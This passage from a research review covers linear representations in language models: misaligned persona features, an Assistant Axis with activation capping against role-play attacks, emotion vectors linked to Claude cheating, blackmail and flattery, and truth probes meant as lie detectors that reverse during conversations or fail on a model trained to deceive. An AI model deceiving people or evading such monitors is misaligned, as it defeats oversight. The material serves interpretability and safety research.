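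Work on open models mostly agrees with OpenAI's result. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partially replicated it in two small models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering a misaligned model with a single feature brought its rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

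### Whether the direction is shared

The strongest challenge is to the claim that different fine-tunes share a direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted directions the same way Soligo and colleagues had, but from models trained on more varied data.

| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
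| OLMo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The directions were similar when both datasets consisted of ordinary conversation, but not when one consisted of code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the OLMo model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing that model's own direction reduced the misalignment.

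A low cosine doesn't rule out a shared component. Suppose two fine-tunes each add one unit along the same misalignment direction, plus three units along a direction specific to its own format. If the three directions are perpendicular, their difference vectors have a cosine of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A sparse autoencoder might separate the shared part, which could be why Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active after training on both code and advice. But they studied a different model, and nobody has shown that this explains the results in OLMo. In practice, a difference vector from one misaligned model may be useless or harmful in another.

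Li, Dai and colleagues also question whether fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer, so single answers are less predictable than this correlation would imply. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such pattern. Persona vectors come from instructions of this kind, so they may not capture everything that fine-tuning does.

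The scores are another weakness. In a sample of 200 answers, the judge's ratings for evil had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings. Most work on persona vectors uses such a judge both to select the answers that define a vector and to measure the vector's effect. If the judge wrongly rates melodramatic answers as evil, the resulting vector may add melodrama and still get a high score.

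### The default assistant

Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant, but they can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where the assistant lies among these characters. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and computed an average activation vector for each role. In all three models, these vectors varied most along a direction with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as consultant and reviewer at the other. The default assistant was near the consultant and reviewer end. They defined the *Assistant Axis* as the assistant's average activations minus the average for all the roles.

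Steering the models away from the assistant persona made them more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and then asked where it came from, it normally named Alibaba, the company that developed it. With steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

The models also moved away from the assistant without any steering. In simulated conversations they stayed close to it while helping with code, but drifted when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own consciousness. To test whether this drift matters, Lu and colleagues put models in various roles and then made harmful requests. A model's position on the axis before a request correlated with the share of harmful answers (*r* = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. The rest depends partly on the role. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from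 the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

To limit drift, the researchers developed *activation capping*. If **v** is the axis, scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the lowest allowed component along it, they replace each activation vector *h* with

*h* − **v** · min(*h* · **v** − *τ*, 0).

With *τ* = 5, a vector whose component is 3 gets 2**v** added, and one whose component is 7 stays the same. Capping 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit based on results from these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones. They also think the assumption that the assistant is a single linear direction is "likely flawed".

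### Emotions in Claude

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) is an exception because it studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting vectors responded to the meaning of a text as well as its wording. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the vectors' activations changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although only the number in the prompt differed.

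The researchers then tested reading and editing on the same behaviour. They had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Readings for "blissful" correlated with an activity's score at 0.71, and those for "hostile" at −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's readings and the scores without steering was a good predictor of how steering with that emotion changed the scores (*r* = 0.85).

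This is some of the best evidence that simple directions work for both reading and editing. The readings predicted which vectors would change the choices and in which direction, whereas probe accuracy predicted steering poorly in Billa's experiments. The result also doesn't depend on a judge, because the choices come from the probabilities Claude gave to the answers "A" and "B". However, these are stated preferences between short descriptions, which may differ from how a model behaves during a long task. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors also affect how often Claude cheats on tasks, resorts to blackmail or flatters users.

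They describe these patterns as "functional emotions" and stress that the term doesn't imply any experience of emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects even to this weaker term, because emotions reorganise how people and animals process information, for example by narrowing attention, and the study doesn't show this in Claude. On this view, the study shows only that Claude represents emotion concepts. The linear representation hypothesis requires only that Claude has these representations and that they affect its output.

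The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, rather than continuously tracking one character's emotional state. That emotion may belong to Claude's assistant character, to the user or to someone in a story, so a monitor can't determine from a high reading for "desperate" who is desperate.

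## Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

One might expect a direction for truth to be more stable than Claude's emotion vectors, since Paris is in France no matter who is speaking. Such a direction could also serve as a lie detector, because a probe could flag any statement that the model asserts while its activations represent it as false.

### True and false statements in Llama 2

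In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for this direction in three sizes of Llama 2. They wrote simple statements that the models could very likely classify correctly as true or false. The statements were, for example, about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger, and some versions contained "not".

To find where the models represent whether a statement is true, the researchers copied individual activation vectors from a prompt containing the statement that Toronto is in Canada into one containing the statement that Chicago is in Canada. Copying the vectors at the end of the statement made the models more likely to call the false statement true, so the researchers studied the activations there. They computed the truth direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

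Marks and Tegmark first tested whether the direction transfers between topics. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. The probes might have been detecting plausible text instead of truth, so Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. These did worse than chance on some datasets, because a likely statement can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country.

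They then tested whether the models use the direction. The prompt gave a statement about a Spanish word and asked the model to label it TRUE or FALSE. Let *D* be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect of adding the direction to a false statement is

(*D* after the addition − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements).

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The reverse test subtracts the direction from true statements.

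| Source of the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities therefore changes what the model says about Spanish words. A linear probe fitted with logistic regression, a standard method, classified the statements with similar accuracy, but its weights changed the smaller model's output much less when used as a steering vector.

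The direction for likely text (last row) also had a large effect, perhaps because truth and likelihood almost coincide in these translations (*r* = 0.95). This experiment alone can't show that the models use truth rather than plausibility, so the case for a truth direction depends heavily on transfer.

Marks and Tegmark also limited their claim to plain factual statements. They left out answers to questions, deception, and cases where a user asks for a wrong answer, and their data couldn't separate true statements from widely believed ones. A lie detector would have to handle all of these.

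### Transfer between topics

Garg, who measured how much of the Othello board one can predict without computing flips, set a similar baseline for truth by training a classifier only on the words and letter sequences of statements. Its accuracy is close to chance on most of the datasets but 97% to 99% on number comparisons, because a large first number usually makes "*x* is larger than *y*" true. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on those comparisons therefore shows little about the model.

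Transfer is a harder test because wording learned on one topic seldom helps on another.

| Training statements | Test statements | Floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

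In the first two rows, the probes close 92% to 98% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. The linear probe for newspaper headline dates closes only 54% of that gap in the largest Llama 2. In the last two rows, Garg does not calculate a share because the floor is well below chance, but the raw scores are poor. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe for "larger than" gets 93% of "smaller than" statements wrong.

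The successful probes were trained on statements together with their opposites, and Marks and Tegmark suggest why this matters. Suppose the activation vector has one number for truth (1 or −1) and one for whether the city and the country belong together (2 or −2). For plain statements, subtracting the average false vector from the average true vector gives the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4).

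| Statement | Activation vector | Score with (2, 4) | Score with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The direction computed from plain statements alone misclassifies every negated statement, even though the model in this example does represent truth. If the training data include both plain and negated statements, the association cancels out in the averages, leaving the direction (2, 0), which classifies both correctly.

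The example also fits the pattern across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the direction from false to true for plain statements is opposite to the one for negated statements. Further up, the two directions are at right angles, and later they align. We would expect this if association were the stronger signal at first and truth gradually became the stronger one.

### Replaying a conversation

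In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether a truth probe keeps working as a conversation goes on, mainly in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "Yes" was correct as often as "No". They put each question to the model, supplied "Yes" as the answer in one run and "No" in another, and recorded the activation vector at the answer token. A logistic regression then learned to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. To summarise how well it worked on a set of questions, they added up

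(probe's score for the factual answer) − (probe's score for the non-factual answer).

This *margin* is positive if the probe mostly favours the facts and negative if it mostly favours the falsehoods.

In a warm-up experiment, a prompt was enough to change the sign of the margin. The researchers told the model that it was "opposite day", asked it to answer every question wrongly, and added two examples of wrong answers. A probe trained without this prompt then rated false answers as factual. The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. For the main experiments, the researchers therefore trained the probe on the general questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to track factual accuracy in both cases.

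They then replayed two scripts as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. They included the chakra conversation to provide less ambiguous cases, because the right answer to questions such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences) is debatable.

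In both conversations the margin for questions about the topic started out positive and became negative. General science facts mostly kept their place. The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
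| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | – | 0% |

A lie detector should flag a model's false answers. After the chakra conversation, every answer about chakras was false, but the probe would have rated most of them as factual.

The stability of general facts is partly a result of the method, because the researchers chose a layer where the probe still worked on those facts after the conversation. But the reversal appeared at nearly every layer where the probe worked, from about a third of the way up. It also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion one. The opposite-day result also appeared in a Qwen model, but that model answered the harder questions too poorly for the other tests. The main finding therefore comes from two conversations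 and one family of models.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering, using a different direction. They took activations from the token just before the answer and found the direction that best predicted a "Yes". With no conversation beforehand, adding this vector pushed the model towards "Yes". After the chakra conversation, it pushed the model towards "No", and after the consciousness conversation, towards "Yes" again. Steering vectors were already known to fail on some single prompts, but here the same vector had different effects on the same questions depending on the preceding conversation. A vector that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another.

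### Role, correlate or movement

At least three explanations of the reversal are possible, and they make different predictions:

- *Role*: the direction tracks what is true according to the character the model is playing. The readings should then change whenever the role changes, but only for claims on which that character departs from the facts.
- *Correlate*: the probe learned something that merely coincided with truth in its training data. A probe trained on examples where the two come apart should then continue to read the truth.
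- *Movement*: the conversation changes the direction along which the model encodes truth. The old probe should then fail on all topics, and a new probe fitted after the conversation should succeed along a different direction.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation. In one script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. When the researchers extended the chakra conversation so that the model criticised its earlier answers, the margin moved back towards the correct answers but did not become positive again. Fiction had much less effect. After the model told a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings for claims from the story barely moved. So the direction depends on whether the model has spoken as someone who holds the view, and not only on what the text has asserted.

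These reversals are less surprising given one theory of how truth directions arise. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model first memorised the facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, because this helped it predict what came next. If a speaker has been wrong about chakras so far, the best prediction is that they will keep being wrong, so a direction learned for prediction reflects the kind of text the model is reading as much as it reflects the world.

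The movement explanation does not easily account for the general facts, which would also have reversed if the whole direction had turned. Still, there is some direct evidence that context turns truth directions. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, computed a truth vector for each statement in four models, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and came closer together in the middle layers, but never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles between the vectors than passages that agreed with it.

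However, a reading reverses only if the direction turns by more than 90°. A smaller turn only weakens the reading, because the component along the old direction shrinks with the cosine of the angle. Each vector also came from a single pair of prompts, one to support the statement and one to refute it, so it may contain much besides truth. The steering result is better evidence that the direction moved, since a vector that first pushed the model towards "Yes" later pushed it towards "No". But that vector came from a different token, and its effect reversed in only one of the two conversations.

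The clearest support for the correlate explanation comes from a controlled game described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could learn either one. On rival trials they are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the required answer will get the truth exactly backwards.

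This happened in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with reinforcement learning to deceive every rival. Jayabahu scored probes by how often they ranked a random trial with value 1 above a random trial with value 0, so chance is 0.5. On rival trials, a probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still linearly readable.

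The probe may have found only a copy of the value given in the prompt. When the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, probes could read it only in later layers, which suggests that they were not reading a copy. But no model reliably deceived rivals in this harder version. The direction that best predicted the truth was also a poor way to change behaviour. Adding it to the reward-trained Gemma, at the strengths tested, made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful.

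Jayabahu's game also shows why differences between refitted probes are weak evidence that the truth direction moved. Across 14 versions of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, probes refitted on each version's ally trials scored from 0.08 to 1.00 on its rival trials. One fixed probe, trained on a separate version, stayed between 0.875 and 1.00, so most of the apparent change came from the refitting.

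Lampinen and colleagues had already taken a similar precaution by training on opposite-day examples, and the readings reversed anyway. This rules out the simplest correlate, the answer that the instructions call for. But the probe could still be tracking what the current speaker sincerely believes. On opposite day, the model plays someone who knows the answers are false, whereas the chakra enthusiast believes them. A probe for sincere belief would therefore pass the opposite-day test and still reverse in the chakra conversation. If that is what the probe reads, the role and correlate explanations differ only on whether the model also keeps a separate record of what is actually true.

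Jayabahu's method could settle that. Researchers would train a probe on many role-play conversations, with correct labels for the claims each character gets wrong, and test it on a new character and topic. If the probe could still tell true claims from false ones, the model would still be representing truth linearly while playing the role. Lampinen and colleagues did not train such a probe. A practical lie detector would also need labelled examples of deception from a model that nobody may yet have caught deceiving.

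## Days, numbers and line lengths: features shaped as curves

A truth probe needs only one direction because it separates just two values. The days of the week fit badly on a line, because Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends despite being consecutive. On a circle, every day is next to both its neighbours. Researchers have found such circles in language models, along with more complicated curves for numbers and for positions in a line of text.

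### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. Any two features together take up two dimensions, so they first needed a way to exclude such pairs. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that meet one of two conditions:

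- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
- The parts are never active together, as with breeds of dog if each breed has its own direction.

A circle meets neither condition. Knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, so the coordinates aren't independent, however we rotate the axes. Both coordinates are also active together, since both are non-zero at nearly every point. Real activations are noisier, so Engels and colleagues scored how close each candidate came to meeting the two conditions.

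The researchers found candidates by grouping sparse autoencoder dictionary directions that had high cosine similarity, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and looking at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century formed circles in the right order. In the newer Mistral 7B, the groups for weekdays and months did too. The three GPT-2 groups ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 on a combined score, though the researchers had already picked them out by eye. They didn't know why they had found so few other interpretable groups. The method may miss many, since Bhalla and colleagues later found that comparing directions failed to reveal the groups belonging to other curves.

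Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is" to test whether models use the circles.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekdays and 12 months right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do these calculations.

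In the other two models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activations to a circle. To turn Monday into Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. The answer to "Two days from Monday" should then become "Sunday". In early layers, this shifted the models' scores towards the expected answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the new day.

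They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and in Mistral the answer depended mainly on the angle. Positions between the days were meaningful too, with "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday.

So the circle carries enough information for the model to identify the day. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by adding ordinary numbers and then converting the sum to a day or month. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate the point around the circle, which would take two-sevenths of a turn to add two days.

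They showed this by swapping part of the activation vector at layer 18 between calendar questions and plain sums. With activations from "6+8=", the model answered a question about months with "February". With activations from "six months after August", it answered a plain sum with 14. Questions with the same answer could produce different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. When the model answered questions such as "twenty months after October" wrongly, the swap still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its mistakes come from converting the sum back into a month. A circle for the answer can be read reliably only from about layer 22. The model seems to use the calendar circles to represent the question and the answer, but to do the calculation in another form.

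### Numbers on a helix

That other form also uses circles, but their periods fit decimal notation instead of the calendar. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, the researchers found patterns in the activations for the numbers 0 to 360 that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps. They also included a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because our number system is decimal.

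Their formula describes a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and

cos(360° × *a*/*T*) and sin(360° × *a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A fitted matrix turns these into an activation vector. One circle combined with a line gives a helix, so the whole shape is called a generalised helix.

On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°. The sum 7 + 8 then works like this:

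| Number | Angle | Point on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| 8 | 288° | (0.31, −0.95) |
| 7 + 8 | 540°, which is the same as 180° | (−1, 0) |

On the circle with period 10, 180° is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. On the circle with period 100, 7 is at 25.2° and 8 is at 28.8°, and these angles add up to 54°, the position of 15. This rules out 5 and 25 but not 115, which the linear part has to exclude. When Feucht and colleagues moved activations from calendar questions into plain sums, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. They suggest that calendar questions never require the model to represent the hundreds.

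Adding the angles is different from adding the vectors. The vectors for 7 and 8 add up to (0, −1.90), which has an angle of 270° and so represents 7.5, the average. To get the right point, the model has to multiply coordinates or do something equivalent:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95) = −1

The same kind of formula gives 0 for the sine. This circle also has no fixed vector for "add 8", because going from 7 to 15 takes a step of (−0.69, 0.95), while going from 2 to 10 takes the opposite step.

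To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activation vector at that number with the vector the helix formula gives for the right number, and measured how much this raised the correct answer's score. The table shows the results at the best layer in GPT-J for three tasks. For comparison, it also shows the results of using the real activation vector, an approximation of that vector from its main dimensions, and a vector from a polynomial curve.

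| Task | Real vector | Main dimensions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |

The helix worked better than the general summary for addition and subtraction but worse for multiplication, so it probably misses part of how GPT-J represents numbers. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect.

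Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J computes the sum across its 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into the answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and only guessed that it uses trigonometric identities like the one above. The helix for the sum explained Llama's behaviour less well than the other models'.

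Feucht and colleagues got closer to that step in Llama. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that fall into groups, each computing the sum for one period. The same neurons handle months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Probes trained on plain sums could also change the answers to calendar questions, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times larger than normal. Other parts of the activation vector therefore probably carry the sum too.

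### Counting characters in a line

Many emails and code files break lines at a fixed width. To predict the breaks, a model has to compute how many characters are left on the line and whether the next word fits, although it receives tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the main example, lines have room for about 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit. Claude correctly predicts a line break. In a matching example with "tin", which fits, it continues the line.

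The average activation vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve rather than a single direction, and capturing 95% of their variation takes six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the number of characters so far with an *R*² of 0.985, just as height alone tells us how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase.

Claude uses this curve to predict line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's dimensions from an early layer, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average vector for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

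At line breaks, the model represents the line's width on a similar curve, and attention heads compare the two curves. An attention head multiplies the vectors of the current token and an earlier token by learned matrices, and the dot product of the results determines how much information it fetches from the earlier token. In what the researchers call *boundary heads*, these matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

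As a simplified example, if each character is a turn of 2° on a circle, a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. If the head rotates the count by 16°, the two coincide and their dot product reaches its maximum of 1. The same happens for a count of 72 and a width of 80, or for any other line with 8 characters left. If both numbers lay on straight lines instead, the matrices could only stretch them, so the dot product would be a multiple of count × width. That product is 2,100 for a count of 42 and a width of 50, but 3,200 for a half-full line of width 80, so no threshold on it could detect that a line is nearly full.

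In Claude, the cosine similarity between counts and widths is at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 after it. A single boundary head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular dimensions, and a linear readout can separate words that fit from words that don't, even though the earlier calculation uses curves.

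Curves also resolve nearby values better. On a straight line from the origin with equal spacing, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Such differences in length are a problem for transformers because they rescale activation vectors before each computation. On a circle of radius 1 with 2° per character, all vectors have the same length, but the vectors for neighbouring counts are only 0.035 apart.

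Adding a second circle, in two new dimensions, that turns by 20° per character increases the distance between neighbouring counts to 0.35. The second circle repeats every 18 characters, but counts that share a position on it have different positions on the first. Every vector has length 1.4, whereas a straight line with the same spacing would need vectors up to 52 long. The number helix has the same advantage. On its circle with period 100, 15 and 16 are only 3.6° apart, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

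The fast circle appears as ripples along the slow one, and Gurnee and colleagues found such ripples in Claude's curve. They argue that a rippled curve is the best compromise when a model has too few dimensions to give each count its own. The drawback is interference, because the representations of some counts that are far apart become slightly similar again.

The researchers also used their account to make the model mispredict line breaks. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break. In records of code changes, where "@@" is a delimiter, they may attend to "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with a strong effect mostly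 came from code.

### Where the curves come from

GPT-2 can't add days or months, so its circles must have some other origin than calendar arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues had found that small networks trained on word counts arrange the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why this happens. Simple word-embedding models learn vectors whose dot products approximate a score for each pair of words, roughly

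log(probability of appearing together / probability expected by chance).

This score depends almost entirely on how far apart two months are in the year, not on which months they are. The researchers call this *translation symmetry*.

Four seasons make an example small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the score is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors give exactly those dot products:

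| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Winter | (1, 1, 0) |
| Spring | (1, 0, 1) |
| Summer | (1, −1, 0) |
| Autumn | (1, 0, −1) |

The first number is the same for every season, and the other two place the seasons in order around a circle. With more words and more realistic scores, the solution also includes smaller circles that turn two, three or more times a year and produce ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues derived these shapes mathematically and found close matches in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

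Their theory also explains why linear probes can read dates and places from curved representations. The coordinates of the curve are waves, and a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could therefore have read latitudes or release dates accurately even if Llama 2 has no straight axis for them.

The circle of months doesn't depend on months appearing together in text. Karkada and colleagues removed the counts of how often months appear together from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months (without the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal, and how often they appear with each month is enough to recover the order. Words for numbers, which aren't seasonal, didn't have this effect.

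*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries. In music, for example, shifting all the notes of a chord or inverting it gives another chord. This symmetry leads chord embeddings to form the circle of fifths.

The proofs cover word embeddings, while the evidence for language models is that the shapes match. Word statistics also don't directly explain Claude's curve for character counts, since these counts are not words in the text. The argument about resolution fits that case better.

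### Circles and onions

Lee and colleagues list the circles and the number helix as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. These shapes contradict the strong form of the hypothesis, but a circle lies in a flat plane, so it is still linear by Olah's definition if it adds to other features and scales. Engels and colleagues accept this, and explain in a later version of their paper that they call the circles non-linear only because one dimension isn't enough to hold them.

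Some of the evidence supports Olah's version directly. In GPT-2, the groups of autoencoder features form a cone in which the angle represents the day and the distance from the tip represents the intensity. In GPT-J, the activation at the end of a sum is well described by adding the helices for *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*.

Olah, writing for Anthropic, suggested that continuity would be evidence against treating the circle as seven separate features, one for each day. An example would be "midnight on Tuesday" lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. The positions of "very early" and "very late" in Mistral are evidence of this kind.

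A recurrent network gives a clearer counterexample. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. Each network had to store the whole sequence in one vector. The smallest networks represented each symbol with the same direction at every position and used the magnitude along that direction to mark the position.

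Decimal numbers work in a similar way. To store the digits 3, 7 and 2 in order, we can add 3, 0.7 and 0.02 to get 3.72. To read them back, we subtract the largest part first, then the next. The researchers compare this to peeling an onion. A weighted sum can't extract the second digit, because the other digits always contribute to the result.

The stored parts add, but the scheme breaks Olah's other requirement, that scaling up a feature's representation should make the feature stronger. Multiplying 0.7 by ten gives 7, which is the same digit in another position.

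Csordás and colleagues tried three methods of replacing symbols in the stored sequence. In the first, they looked for a separate linear subspace for each position. In the second, they looked for one for each pair of neighbouring symbols. In the third, they added the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled for the position. The table shows how often each method worked.

| Size of the vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
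|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The evidence that small networks use an onion is that both linear methods fail in them. Probes for reading all the symbols at once, including a non-linear one, also failed there, while probes that removed the symbols one by one succeeded. The success of the onion edit isn't enough to prove that a network uses an onion, because the edit also works in large networks, which have separate subspaces. The edit still works by adding a vector, chosen for the old symbol, the new symbol and the position, even though a linear probe can't read the feature it changes in small networks.

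Researchers have found no clear case of an onion in a transformer. Csordás and colleagues tested only recurrent networks, and the survey by Lee and colleagues lists onions only in those. The closest claim is in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), which suggests that in some transformers the length of the activation vector reflects how deeply a word is nested in its sentence. The paper calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, encoding depth in the vector's length is different from storing several symbols along the same directions, as an onion does.

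Csordás and colleagues think onions could arise in large language models, which have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions. But onions would be less useful in transformers, because attention heads can fetch earlier tokens directly instead of recovering them from one vector. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that they are absent, because most searches use linear probes and linear edits, and both failed on the small recurrent networks.

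## Steering along a curve instead of a straight line

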